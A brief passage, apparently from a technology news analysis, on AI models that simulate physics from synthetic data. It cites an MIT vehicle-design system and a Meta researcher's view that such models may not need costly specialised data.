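The two approaches may not stay separate. MIT's *With a feel for physics, AI models simulate a wider range* describes a system that learned from synthetic data about motion and could help engineers test vehicle designs with fewer physical experiments. Its developers hope to extend it to weather, materials and realistic video. Fei Sha, a researcher at Meta who was not involved, said the work challenges the belief that such models need costly, specialized data. If he is right, rivals could build useful physics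 models without the enormous simulations that Accelerated Understanding's approach seems to require.
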